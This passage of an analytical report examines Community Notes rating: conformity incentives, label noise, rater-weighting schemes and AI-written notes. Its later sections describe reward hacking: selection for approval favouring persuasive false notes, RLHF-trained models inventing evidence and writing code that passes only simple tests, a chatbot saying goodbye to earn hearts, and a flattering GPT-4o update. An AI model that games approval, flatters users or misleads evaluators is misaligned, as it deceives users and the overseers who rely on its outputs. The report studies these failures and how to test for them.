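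Their best answer to this objection is to compare earlier contributors with newcomers. From October to January, earlier contributors moved an average of 0.049 towards the majority, while newcomers barely moved. An influx of newcomers can't change who belonged to the earlier group, and if the model's zero point had shifted, the newcomers should have appeared to move as well. The size of the effect depends on which version of X's code is used, though. The share of earlier contributors on the minority side fell by 6.6 percentage points with the 2022 code and by 3.0 with the 2025 code.

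The rule's timing is harder to reconcile with conformity. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes an announcement that the requirement began in September for new contributors only and later applied retroactively to everyone. At first, earlier contributors could keep writing without earning a Rating Impact of five, yet they moved more than the newcomers, who had to earn it.

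Alimohammadi and colleagues could reply that newcomers conformed from their first rating, which would leave no change to observe. Earlier contributors may also have cared about their scores before the requirement applied to them. Checking whether earlier contributors changed how they rated again when the rule became retroactive would help settle this. The evidence is consistent with conformity but doesn't establish that the reward caused it.

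### A model of conformity

Alimohammadi and colleagues also worked out what would happen if raters did conform. In their model, a contributor has a private view of a note, *r*, and expects the crowd to settle on a consensus, *m*. They choose a report, *a*, that makes this total cost as small as possible:

ρ(a − r)² + (1 − ρ)(a − m)².

The first part is the cost of misreporting their own view, and the second is the cost of disagreeing with the expected result. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they place on their own view. The cost is lowest when

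a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m.

In the model, a rater who thinks a note deserves 0.2 but expects a consensus of 0.8 reports 0.35 if ρ, the weight on their own view, is 0.75. If ρ is 0.5, they report 0.5, which corresponds to Somewhat Helpful. The model assumes that ρ is lower for controversial notes, so ratings of those notes reflect raters' private views less.

If all raters report honestly, the estimated note intercepts approach the true values as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If raters conform, at least some of the estimates converge to the wrong value, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct them.

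Conformity also shifts raters' estimated positions. On average, these become

w × true position + (1 − w) × c,

where *w* is an average of ρ that gives more weight to divisive notes, and *c* is a constant on the majority's side of zero. With a *w* of 0.8 and a *c* of 0.3, a minority rater at −0.5 appears at −0.34, while one at −0.05 appears at +0.02. The second person now looks like a member of the majority, so the minority seems both smaller and more moderate than it is.

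These results follow from assuming that people conform, so they aren't further evidence that people do. The model also leaves out the option of not rating a note, and the move away from controversial subjects suggests that this option is important. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent they are instead of by whether they match the outcome.

The same reasoning would apply to AI preference labels if a company paid or dismissed annotators according to how often they agreed with the majority. Annotators could try to match the majority without seeing each other's answers, by guessing that most people prefer, say, the longer response. However, the size of any effect on X is a poor guide to its size among paid annotators, who have different stakes and usually can't skip items.

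### How missing dissent looks like agreement

Suppose all 60 people in the majority camp approve a note. In the minority camp, 10 people approve it and the other 30 think it is bad. The table shows what the archive would contain if everyone rated honestly, if half of the 30 critics stayed silent, or if 10 of them marked the note Helpful because they expected it to be published.

| | All rate honestly | 15 critics stay silent | 10 critics conform |
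|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings | 70 of 100 | 70 of 85 | 80 of 100 |
| Approval in the minority camp | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Gap between the camps | 75 points | 60 points | 50 points |
| Average of the two camps' approval | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Each person's opinion is the same in every column, but the gap between the camps shrinks when critics stay silent or conform. The note's score rises too, because the last row is roughly what a bridging algorithm rewards. Bridging corrects for the minority's size, but not for minority critics who don't rate or who hide their views.

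Partisans who seek out notes to reject have the opposite effect, making the gap look larger. The archive can't show which effect is stronger. X could find out by asking randomly chosen contributors to rate randomly chosen notes and telling half of them that these ratings wouldn't affect their scores. The difference between the two halves would measure conformity. Comparing the half whose scores were still at stake with people who chose to rate the same notes would measure the effect of letting people choose what to rate.

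## How much of the disagreement is label noise?

Random slips account for at most a little over a third of the variation in note ratings, and probably for less. This ceiling is the share of variation that remains unexplained after the best available model fit. It includes any slips because no model can predict when someone will press a different button for no lasting reason. The ceiling doesn't cover predictable label noise. If we use the ratings to measure accuracy, a partisan who rejects every accurate correction of their own side adds errors, but a model can predict them, so they aren't part of the unexplained share.

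### Dividing up the variation

We square the typical errors to divide a rating's variation into parts, because squared errors, unlike typical errors, can be added and subtracted. Andreou and Sirivianos's held-out errors on the July 2026 data, when squared, are 0.1422 for a model with only rater and note intercepts, 0.0952 with one viewpoint factor and 0.0840 with two. The first factor removes 33% of the squared error that the intercepts leave, and the second removes 12% of the rest.

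The figure for total variation has to come from another source. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that 59.6% of the ratings released by June 2025 were Helpful, 3.0% Somewhat Helpful and 37.4% Not Helpful. That mix has a variance of about 0.230.

| Part of the variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency and note quality together | 0.088 | 38% |
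| First viewpoint factor | 0.047 | 20% |
| Second viewpoint factor | 0.011 | 5% |
| Residual | 0.084 | 37% |

The shares are approximate because the total comes from a different release. Leniency and note quality are in one row because Andreou and Sirivianos included both in every fit.

Someone who stopped at one factor would have treated the second viewpoint as noise. The same is true of the 2024 ratings that Goyal and colleagues used, where a second viewpoint factor cut the squared error by 13%, from 0.082 to 0.071. Differences in how strongly raters respond to a note's quality, which might reflect how attentive they are, explain little of this reduction. When the model allowed for those differences, the second factor still cut the error from 0.079 to 0.069.

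Some of the remaining 0.084 comes from having too few ratings to place raters accurately, not from noise. In the June 2026 data, where the average rater had 199 ratings instead of 105, the two-factor model left a squared error of 0.0775. The notes in the two releases also differed, so the extra ratings may not explain the whole gap.

The form also adds some error. A rater who thinks a note deserves 0.75 has to choose between 0.5 and 1. Either choice leaves a residual of 0.25, even if the rater would make the same choice every time.

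The residual can also grow when the crowd or its incentives change. Alimohammadi and colleagues used each week's fit to predict the following week's ratings. Twitter began rewarding agreement with a note's final status in September 2022, and the squared error rose from 0.093 in the three months before 1 October to 0.163 in the three months after. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole 76% increase. Conformity or an influx of contributors with short histories could have made ratings harder to predict from raters' viewpoints.

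### Asking the same person twice

Researchers could measure random inconsistency directly by asking people to rate the same note again after they had forgotten their first answer. If the random part of a rating has variance *v*, the average squared difference between one person's two answers is 2*v*. If all of the residual variance of 0.084 were random, the average squared difference would be 0.168, so contributors would switch between Helpful and Not Helpful about 17% of the time. If they switched only 8% of the time, random inconsistency would explain about half of the residual variance.

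X's public files probably can't be used to check whether people rate the same note consistently, since they seem to keep only each person's latest rating. Researchers rarely run this kind of check on other data either. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a search of the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research, which found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported one.

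Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated or similar items in two existing datasets with 100-point scales. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The same person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points, which the researchers counted as inconsistent, in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator who saw the same exchange three times (a user's "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply) scored it 10, 50 and 100.

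The PluriHarms figure overstates the noise, because 392 of the 673 pairs compared prompts that the researchers thought differed in harmfulness. For prompts they considered equivalent, 16.7% of pairs differed by more than 30 points. Those prompts were still worded differently, so some annotators may have been reacting to the wording rather than answering at random.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency doesn't simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This may be partly an effect of the scale, though, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency may therefore select severe annotators over careful ones.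 The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

### A split crowd or a hesitant one

Without repeated answers from the same annotators, a crowd split between two groups with different preferences can produce the same totals as a crowd that shares one mild preference. Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose A with probability 0.2. Overall, annotators choose A 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. The total would be the same if every annotator chose A with probability 0.62.

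| | Split crowd | Hesitant crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels favouring A | 62% | 62% |
| Lead for A that a reward model learns | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Lead for A within each group | 2.20 and −1.39 | 0.49 |
| Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | 76% | 53% |
| Labels that go against a person's own usual choice | 14% | 38% |

The leads are log-odds, the scale the Bradley–Terry model uses, so 62% for A gives ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. In the split crowd, that lead matches neither group's preference, because one group strongly prefers A and the other clearly prefers B.

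We would overestimate the noise in the table's split crowd if we took A to be the correct answer. That would count 38% of the labels as wrong, although people depart from their own usual choice only 14% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a similarly high estimate for real data, flagging 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, as noisy. Some of those labels may be mistakes and others may be minority tastes. To tell them apart, we would need to know how the same annotators answered a second time.

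One common adjustment gives each annotator a "rationality" parameter that sets how decisive their choices are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this reduces all differences between annotators to one number that stays the same in every context. In the example, that number would multiply a shared lead for A. Only a negative multiplier could turn a lead of 0.49 into −1.39, and it would describe the second group as people who reliably choose the worse answer.

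### Where annotator-error models fail

The classic way to estimate annotators' errors also assumes that each item has one right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where several observers may disagree and nobody knows the true response. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each observer departs from them. It then recalculates the likely answers, giving more weight to observers with fewer apparent errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

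Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first says "yes" and the others say "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds of "yes" are 9 × (2/3) × (2/3), or four to one. The method can therefore correctly overrule a majority, given accurate estimates of each annotator's reliability.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind this method. Each item has one true label, each annotator has a fixed table of error rates, and annotators' errors are independent given the true label. A split crowd breaks these assumptions. Suppose the 60% group likes long answers, the 40% group likes short ones, and both judge many pairs. The method would label the longer answer as the true one and estimate that the smaller group is right only 20% of the time. Each of that group's votes for a short answer would then count as evidence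 for the long one, multiplying its odds by four.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested several models of this kind on simulated data, where everyone's true opinion was known. It split 150 annotators into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, and varied how often the two groups disagreed and how often individuals answered at random. As the groups disagreed more often, the standard models still recovered the majority's answers but missed more of the minority's. The paper's own model, also called NUTMEG, allows one true answer per group and recovered most answers for both. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one answer per item.

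NUTMEG needs to know each annotator's group, which X's files don't record. Researchers could infer the groups from past ratings, but errors in assigning annotators to groups would carry over into the estimates of noise. When groups rarely disagreed, the model also overestimated how often they did, so it can count noise as a real difference between groups.

Whether to look for one answer or several depends on what the labels are for. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to two sets of judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations and found that its results did not match the actual spread of opinion. The study doesn't consider this a failure, because the method is meant to find a single answer. A single answer is useful when the question is whether a note misquotes its source, but not when it is how long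 an answer should be.

### Why annotators disagree about AI outputs

Most disagreements over AI outputs seem to concern taste or unclear requests. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people score each response from 1 to 5. Annotators disagreed on 24% of HelpSteer2's response pairs and 39% of MultiPref's. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes, several of which can apply to one disagreement. The causes include the following.

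| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports this, but less firmly than repeated answers would, because seeing that one response is much longer than the other doesn't tell a reader that length caused the disagreement. The researchers also left out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, where people are most likely to choose at random, so their samples may understate the share of noise in the labels as a whole.

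Label noise is easiest to identify when a response contains an error. If an annotator prefers an answer because they missed a false statement in it, their label is wrong as a measure of accuracy. But another annotator may notice a small error and still prefer that answer for its clarity.

Ordinary reward models don't distinguish pairs of answers that divide annotators from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's scores, and it scored the preferred answer an average of 1.57 points higher when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they strongly favoured opposite answers, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. Across all the single-score models in the study, a small gap between the two scores was no better than chance at identifying divided pairs. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem.

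### Should consistent raters count for more?

If some raters are noisier than others, an algorithm could give the steadier ones more weight. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose doing this with inverse-variance weighting. They fit the usual model, calculate each rater's average squared residual, and then fit the model again with each rater's squared errors divided by that average. A rater whose residuals are typically 0.2 gets four times the weight of one whose residuals are typically 0.4. X's rule drops raters who often disagree with the provisional result, whereas this method lets a steady dissenter keep their influence.

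Alimohammadi and colleagues tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, each time predicting the following week's ratings. The mean absolute residual was 5.7% lower than with the usual model, and the median was 28% lower. The much larger drop in the median suggests that the method mostly improved predictions that were already good. We would expect this from weights that favour predictable raters, and it doesn't show that the notes' scores became more accurate.

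Goyal and colleagues object that predictable raters are often the wrong ones to reward. If someone marks every note Helpful, their residuals reflect only the differences in quality that they ignored. If those differences are typically 0.2, the average squared residual is 0.04. A careful rater might approve 70% of a set of notes for which the model predicts the same rating, and reject the other 30% for good reasons that the model doesn't include. The careful rater's average squared residual is 0.21, so the person who approves everything gets about five times as much weight. Committed partisans can benefit in the same way. In the 2024 ratings, this kind of weight rose sharply with a rater's distance from the political centre.

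The alternative from Goyal and colleagues rewards raters for following quality rather than for being predictable. It multiplies each note's quality by the rater's responsiveness, ρ:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + ρ × note quality + (rater factor × note factor).

Every rater starts with a ρ of 1. The model subtracts each rater's leniency and viewpoint from their ratings, and ρ stays near 1 or rises if what remains goes up and down with the estimated quality of the notes. ρ falls towards zero for a rater who approves everything. In the fitted model, the least responsive 1% of raters had less than half the usual influence, and the most responsive 1% had at least 1.45 times the usual influence.

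This trait is hard to measure in occasional raters. The correlation between estimates from the two halves of a person's ratings was 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for those with at least 500.

The new model reduced the squared error on held-out ratings by only 2.6%, but it reached stable scores with fewer ratings. For popular notes, it needed about 30 ratings to match the usual model's accuracy at 40, and about 96 to match its accuracy at 160. However, Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each model's early score for a note with the same model's later score, and they acknowledge that a consistently wrong model could do well on this measure.

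They therefore also tested the new model on simulated ratings, where each note's true quality was known. When 30% of the raters ignored quality, the new model lowered the error in the notes' scores from 0.194 to 0.143. When no raters ignored it, the error fell only from 0.107 to 0.101. All the good raters in the simulation responded to the true quality, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when most of a crowd makes the same mistake.

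Suppose the crowd judges eight of ten notes correctly and an expert judges all ten correctly. If every note lies equally far above or below average, the expert's ρ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, before the penalty moves it back towards 1. A rater who shares the crowd's two mistakes gets a ρ of 1. Goyal and colleagues reply that the expert's ρ will rise if later ratings prove the expert right. That could happen with breaking news, as better evidence spreads, but it is less likely when a note cites a misleading source that both sides trust.

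Consistency is a similarly limited test for AI preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each annotator could answer consistently, so a consistency test wouldn't reveal that they are judging different things. Before giving consistent annotators more weight, developers could check whether they are also right more often on questions with known answers. X could do the same for its raters by asking fact-checkers to judge a random sample of notes. Neither check would show whose judgment deserves more weight on matters of taste, such as the quality of a wedding speech.

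### Errors when every rater is honest

The algorithm can make many wrong decisions even when raters are honest and make few random slips. Truong and colleagues showed this by giving simulated notes a true helpfulness and viewpoint, generating ratings for them, and running X's published code on those ratings. They counted a note as deserving publication if its true helpfulness and viewpoint met X's usual thresholds. They also simulated deliberate manipulation, but the figures below are for honest raters.

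They measured four kinds of error. In the table's invented example, 200 of 1,000 notes deserve publication. The algorithm publishes 100 notes, and 80 of those deserve it.

| Error rate | Invented example | Everyone rates every note | Realistic number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression: helpful notes that stay unpublished | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.3% | Over 40% |
| Pollution: published notes that are unhelpful | 20 of 100 (20%) | 7.0% | Up to almost 80% |
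| Infiltration: unhelpful notes that get published | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 2.7% | Rarely over 20% |
| Waste: unpublished notes that are helpful | 120 of 900 (13%) | 0.5% | Rarely over 20% |

The algorithm was very accurate when 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes. It did much worse in simulations with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, where fewer than 1% of the possible ratings existed. In the mildest of these conditions, suppression and pollution were 30–40% according to the paper's discussion, slightly below the suppression figure in its results. The two sets of simulations also used different spreads of note quality, so missing ratings may not explain the whole difference.

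Random slips explain little of the disagreement in Truong and colleagues' simulation, because the simulated raters were nearly deterministic. A rater whose underlying score for a note was 0.6 would mark it Helpful about 95% of the time. The errors depended more on how raters differed. Suppression exceeded 80% when raters varied widely in leniency, and pollution approached 80% when the notes were highly polarised. Both rates rose when raters mainly rated notes from their own side and fell when they mainly rated notes from the other side.

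Many of the wrongly published notes fell just short of deserving publication. In the condition without polarisation, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication.

These rates aren't estimates of X's real error rates. Truong and colleagues chose settings that reproduced the real mix of Helpful and Not Helpful ratings, but other settings would have reproduced it too. Their simulation also defines true helpfulness as the approval that remains after accounting for raters' leniency and viewpoint, so a note that raters on both sides wrongly believed would still count as helpful.

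## What happens when AI systems are optimised for crowd approval?

An AI writer could regularly produce notes that raters on both sides wrongly believe if its developers select or train it for approval, whereas a person who writes such a note has usually made an honest mistake. Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, warned of this "helpfulness hacking" in 2025 while arguing for letting AI write notes. They thought the danger could grow as models improve, because a stronger model can assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim, true or false. They also warned of a milder failure, in which a writer that only maximises its predicted score settles on one bland, inoffensive style.

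Evaluations of AI-written notes have mostly measured whether raters like them, so they can't show whether helpfulness hacking is happening. Better evidence that optimising for approval can harm accuracy comes from experiments on models that answer questions, write code or chat.

### How selection can favour false notes

Suppose an AI writer drafts several notes on a post and submits the one that raters will like best. Accurate notes make up 90% of its drafts, and 70% of raters approve of each one. Another 9% are false and clumsy, and 30% of raters approve of each. The last 1% are false but so polished that 90% of raters approve of each.

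| Drafts to choose from | Average approval of the chosen note | Chance that the chosen note is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 90% |
| 3 | 71% | 97% |
| 10 | 72% | 90% |
| 100 | 83% | 37% |

Choosing from three drafts makes the notes more accurate because it filters out clumsy errors. With 100 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is both false and polished, and such a draft is always chosen. Approval keeps rising with the number of drafts, so a developer who tracked only approval would see steady progress. Checking accuracy at three drafts would not reveal the problem at 100 either.

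The outcome depends on which drafts raters like best. If the most polished drafts were all accurate, heavier selection would do no harm. If they were vague but not false, it would produce the bland notes that Li and colleagues describe. Training on approval can have a similar effect to choosing from many drafts, because it makes the highest-scoring kinds of output more common.

### An AI writer on trial

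For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They instructed it to use sources from across the political spectrum. X supplied posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. One language model, Grok, searched the web and X for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The writer skipped 29.0% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% for lack of evidence.

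The AI system submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets 108,169 ratings. On average, AI notes received a higher share of Helpful ratings than human notes from raters in all three viewpoint groups.

| Raters | Helpful, AI notes | Helpful, human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
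| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Li and Bakker also fitted a model in which the AI notes' advantage varies with a rater's viewpoint factor, *f*. On the rating scale from 0 to 1, the estimated advantage is

0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*².

The predicted advantage of AI notes over human notes is 0.104 for a rater at the centre, or about ten extra Helpful ratings in every hundred. It is 0.100 for a rater at −0.5, on the left, but only 0.013 for one at +0.5, on the right. Beyond about +0.55, the formula predicts that human notes do better. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better across the political spectrum, which holds for the three group averages but may not for raters far to the right. A simple curve can fit poorly at its ends, so the exact point where human notes start to do better is uncertain.

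The advantage looks smaller when the same people judge both kinds of note on the same post. In 21,978 such comparisons, raters gave both notes the same verdict 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI's note 15.8% of the time and the person's 13.2%. Li and Bakker then recalculated the note intercepts using only raters who had judged every note on a post. AI notes scored 0.019 higher after adjustment, about a twentieth of the 0.40 that a note needs for publication. Part of the larger advantage may therefore come from differences between posts. When they used a separate baseline for each post rather than for each note, the advantage at the centre fell from 0.104 to 0.066.

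Raters could see which notes came from an AI, so their attitudes to AI may also have influenced the results, in either direction.

### Better liked, but more accurate?

The reasons raters ticked suggest that they liked the AI notes' sources. They credited the note with good sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 51.2% for human notes. The next table covers critical ratings (Not Helpful or Somewhat Helpful).

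| Complaint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |

When raters marked the AI writer's notes "not needed", it was often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Its notes were also longer than people's and harder to read, but its advantage at the centre fell only to 0.088 after adjustment for these and other measurable features of the text. The advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

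These results don't show that the AI notes were more accurate. When raters criticised a note, they were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether an AI or a person wrote it. AI notes drew fewer critical ratings, so they probably drew fewer complaints about errors overall, but raters wouldn't complain about a false note that convinced them all. The AI writer cited websites with better records for factual reporting, averaging 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.21 for the websites that people cited. But a note can misreport a reliable source, and only an independent check of the notes, like the expert audits of human notes, would reveal that.

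### Why two studies disagree about publication

X published a smaller share of Li and Bakker's AI notes (13.07%) than of the human notes on the same posts (18.02%). The R Street Institute found the reverse in the seven months to March 2026, when X published 18.0% of notes by 24 AI writers and 8.9% of notes by people.

Much of the conflict comes from which human notes each study counted. The R Street Institute counted every human note on any post, including posts that few contributors saw. About 18% of those notes argued that a post was not misleading, which AI writers cannot do. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that users had flagged and the study's AI had judged worth correcting. Such posts are more likely to attract raters and to need a note, which would help explain why the human publication rate was twice as high.

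The AI writer could draft a note only after users had flagged a post, and people wrote 66.0% of their notes before the AI note on the same post appeared. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. Among notes with similar exposure, the gap in publication rates nearly disappears.

| Notes compared | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
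| Li and Bakker, at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Li and Bakker, written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| R Street Institute, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Together, the two adjustments suggest that the AI writer's deficit is mostly due to its notes arriving late, though each has a limitation. Requiring 30 ratings favours notes that X has already published, because publication attracts ratings. The other comparison rests on a small sample, as only 190 AI notes had a human note written within an hour.

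In both studies, AI notes that reached a verdict were rated helpful more often than human ones. The rates were 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes in the R Street Institute's data, and Li and Bakker's counts imply about 92% and 81%. The institute treats this rate as a measure of quality, but the rate excludes undecided notes, including those that the algorithm held back because their support was one-sided. A writer could therefore have a high rate while failing to win over both camps on most contested posts.

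### From one bot to more than half of published notes

Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that an AI writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle had become the most prolific contributor by November 2025. The R Street Institute found that AI writers' share of proposed notes rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI writers produced 50.3% of all published notes, according to the news site Indicator.

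Indicator initially thought that hobbyists and researchers ran these accounts, but X's paper and code later showed that X ran most of them. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, found that six accounts using X's Community Writer wrote 55% of published notes in September 2026 and more than 90% of all AI notes. Counting notes the accounts deleted, X published about 9% of their submissions, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific people. The accounts' large share is due more to volume and speed than to an unusual success rate.

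Raters still catch some of these accounts' errors. Columbia Journalism Review found AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president during his second term, and raters kept them from being shown. Zesty Walnut Grackle also wrote the false note about the No Kings video and later acknowledged the error. But mistakes about who is president are easy to spot, so these cases are weak evidence of how raters would handle subtler errors.

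### Filtering notes for approval

X gives AI writers a tool called ClaimOpinion that scores a draft note before they submit it. X trained the tool, a small language model, on raters' opinions rather than on checks of the facts, to predict which reasons raters will tick and what status a note will receive. A high score means raters will probably think the note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. X also uses the tool when deciding which new AI writers to admit. At least 30% of a writer's trial notes must score above the 20th percentile of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

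Miller and colleagues explain that the Community Writer relies throughout on predicting how raters will respond. It takes up to three drafts from each of two versions of Grok and keeps the one from each version that ClaimOpinion scores highest. Further filters predict whether raters will approve and check for patterns that recently failed. One filter examines evidence instead, by comparing screenshots of the cited pages with the images or video in the post. After submission, the system checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to be published, sometimes after only three ratings.

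In June 2026, this process drafted notes in about 240,000 cases, submitted about 40,000 notes and got about 3,600 published. X's submission limits encourage such filtering. An AI writer can submit 50 notes a day if its published notes exceed its rejected ones by 10% of its recent output, and 500 a day if they exceed them by 20%.

All these filters select for approval, but they are not evidence of reward hacking in training. Li and Bakker's writer used general-purpose models with instructions and filters, and none of them learned from the ratings its notes received. A writer that only discards drafts with low ClaimOpinion scores doesn't learn from its ratings either. Such filters could still let through persuasive errors, as in the example with 100 drafts, though choosing from three drafts is a much weaker form of selection.

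Of the Community Writer's two models, X trained only CN Grok further on Community Notes data. CN Grok could in principle have learned to write notes that are better liked without being more accurate. Miller and colleagues can't tell whether it did, because they measured publication, speed, views and the use of raters' time, but not accuracy.

X may already have the notes needed to test for helpfulness hacking. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit a note from ordinary Grok 4.20 alongside the one from CN Grok. Fact-checkers could judge these pairs without knowing which model wrote which note. If CN Grok's notes won more approval from raters but contained more errors, that would be good evidence of helpfulness hacking.

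Rewriting notes in response to feedback doesn't guarantee approval, either. De and colleagues found that X published collaborative notes at a lower rate than notes written only by people or only by AI. They identified a shortage of ratings as a main obstacle.

### What training on approval does to a model

To detect reward hacking, researchers need to measure approval and accuracy before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They had correct answers to the questions and tests for the programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the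 two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

| | Answers, specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
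| Judges' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, for example by selecting favourable passages or inventing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed simple tests but failed others. This resembles helpfulness hacking more closely than fooling a reward model does, because the people themselves became more likely to approve wrong outputs.

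The models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The judges also worked under time limits and might have caught more errors if given an hour. But raters on X may judge quickly too, as the crowdworkers in Allen and colleagues' study did.

Meta tried training on a much more limited signal, the heart that users can add to a chatbot's message. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict these "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

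| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily optimised chatbot began saying goodbye when users were not leaving, in some cases after every message. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

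Han and colleagues say in their summary that the chatbot kept its helpfulness, but its helpfulness score fell by 0.25 at the highest weight, even though helpfulness was one of the rewards. The loss is modest. If the score fell equally on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time.

The reward model's poor ability to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones is more relevant to notes. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score still had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions. A model can therefore predict approval very well without tracking accuracy, so ClaimOpinion's ability to predict ratings would not by itself make it a good filter for false notes.

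A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The company had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

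Later experiments found other forms of reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of trained models whose answers had become too long or too cautious. Excessive caution is the nearest chatbot equivalent of a bland note. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to judge answers by writing critiques of them. The researchers first rewarded it for covering the points that human critics had made, and it learned to write too many critiques. They then switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points, but after long training the model kept repeating the same critique. Its reward for matching human critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

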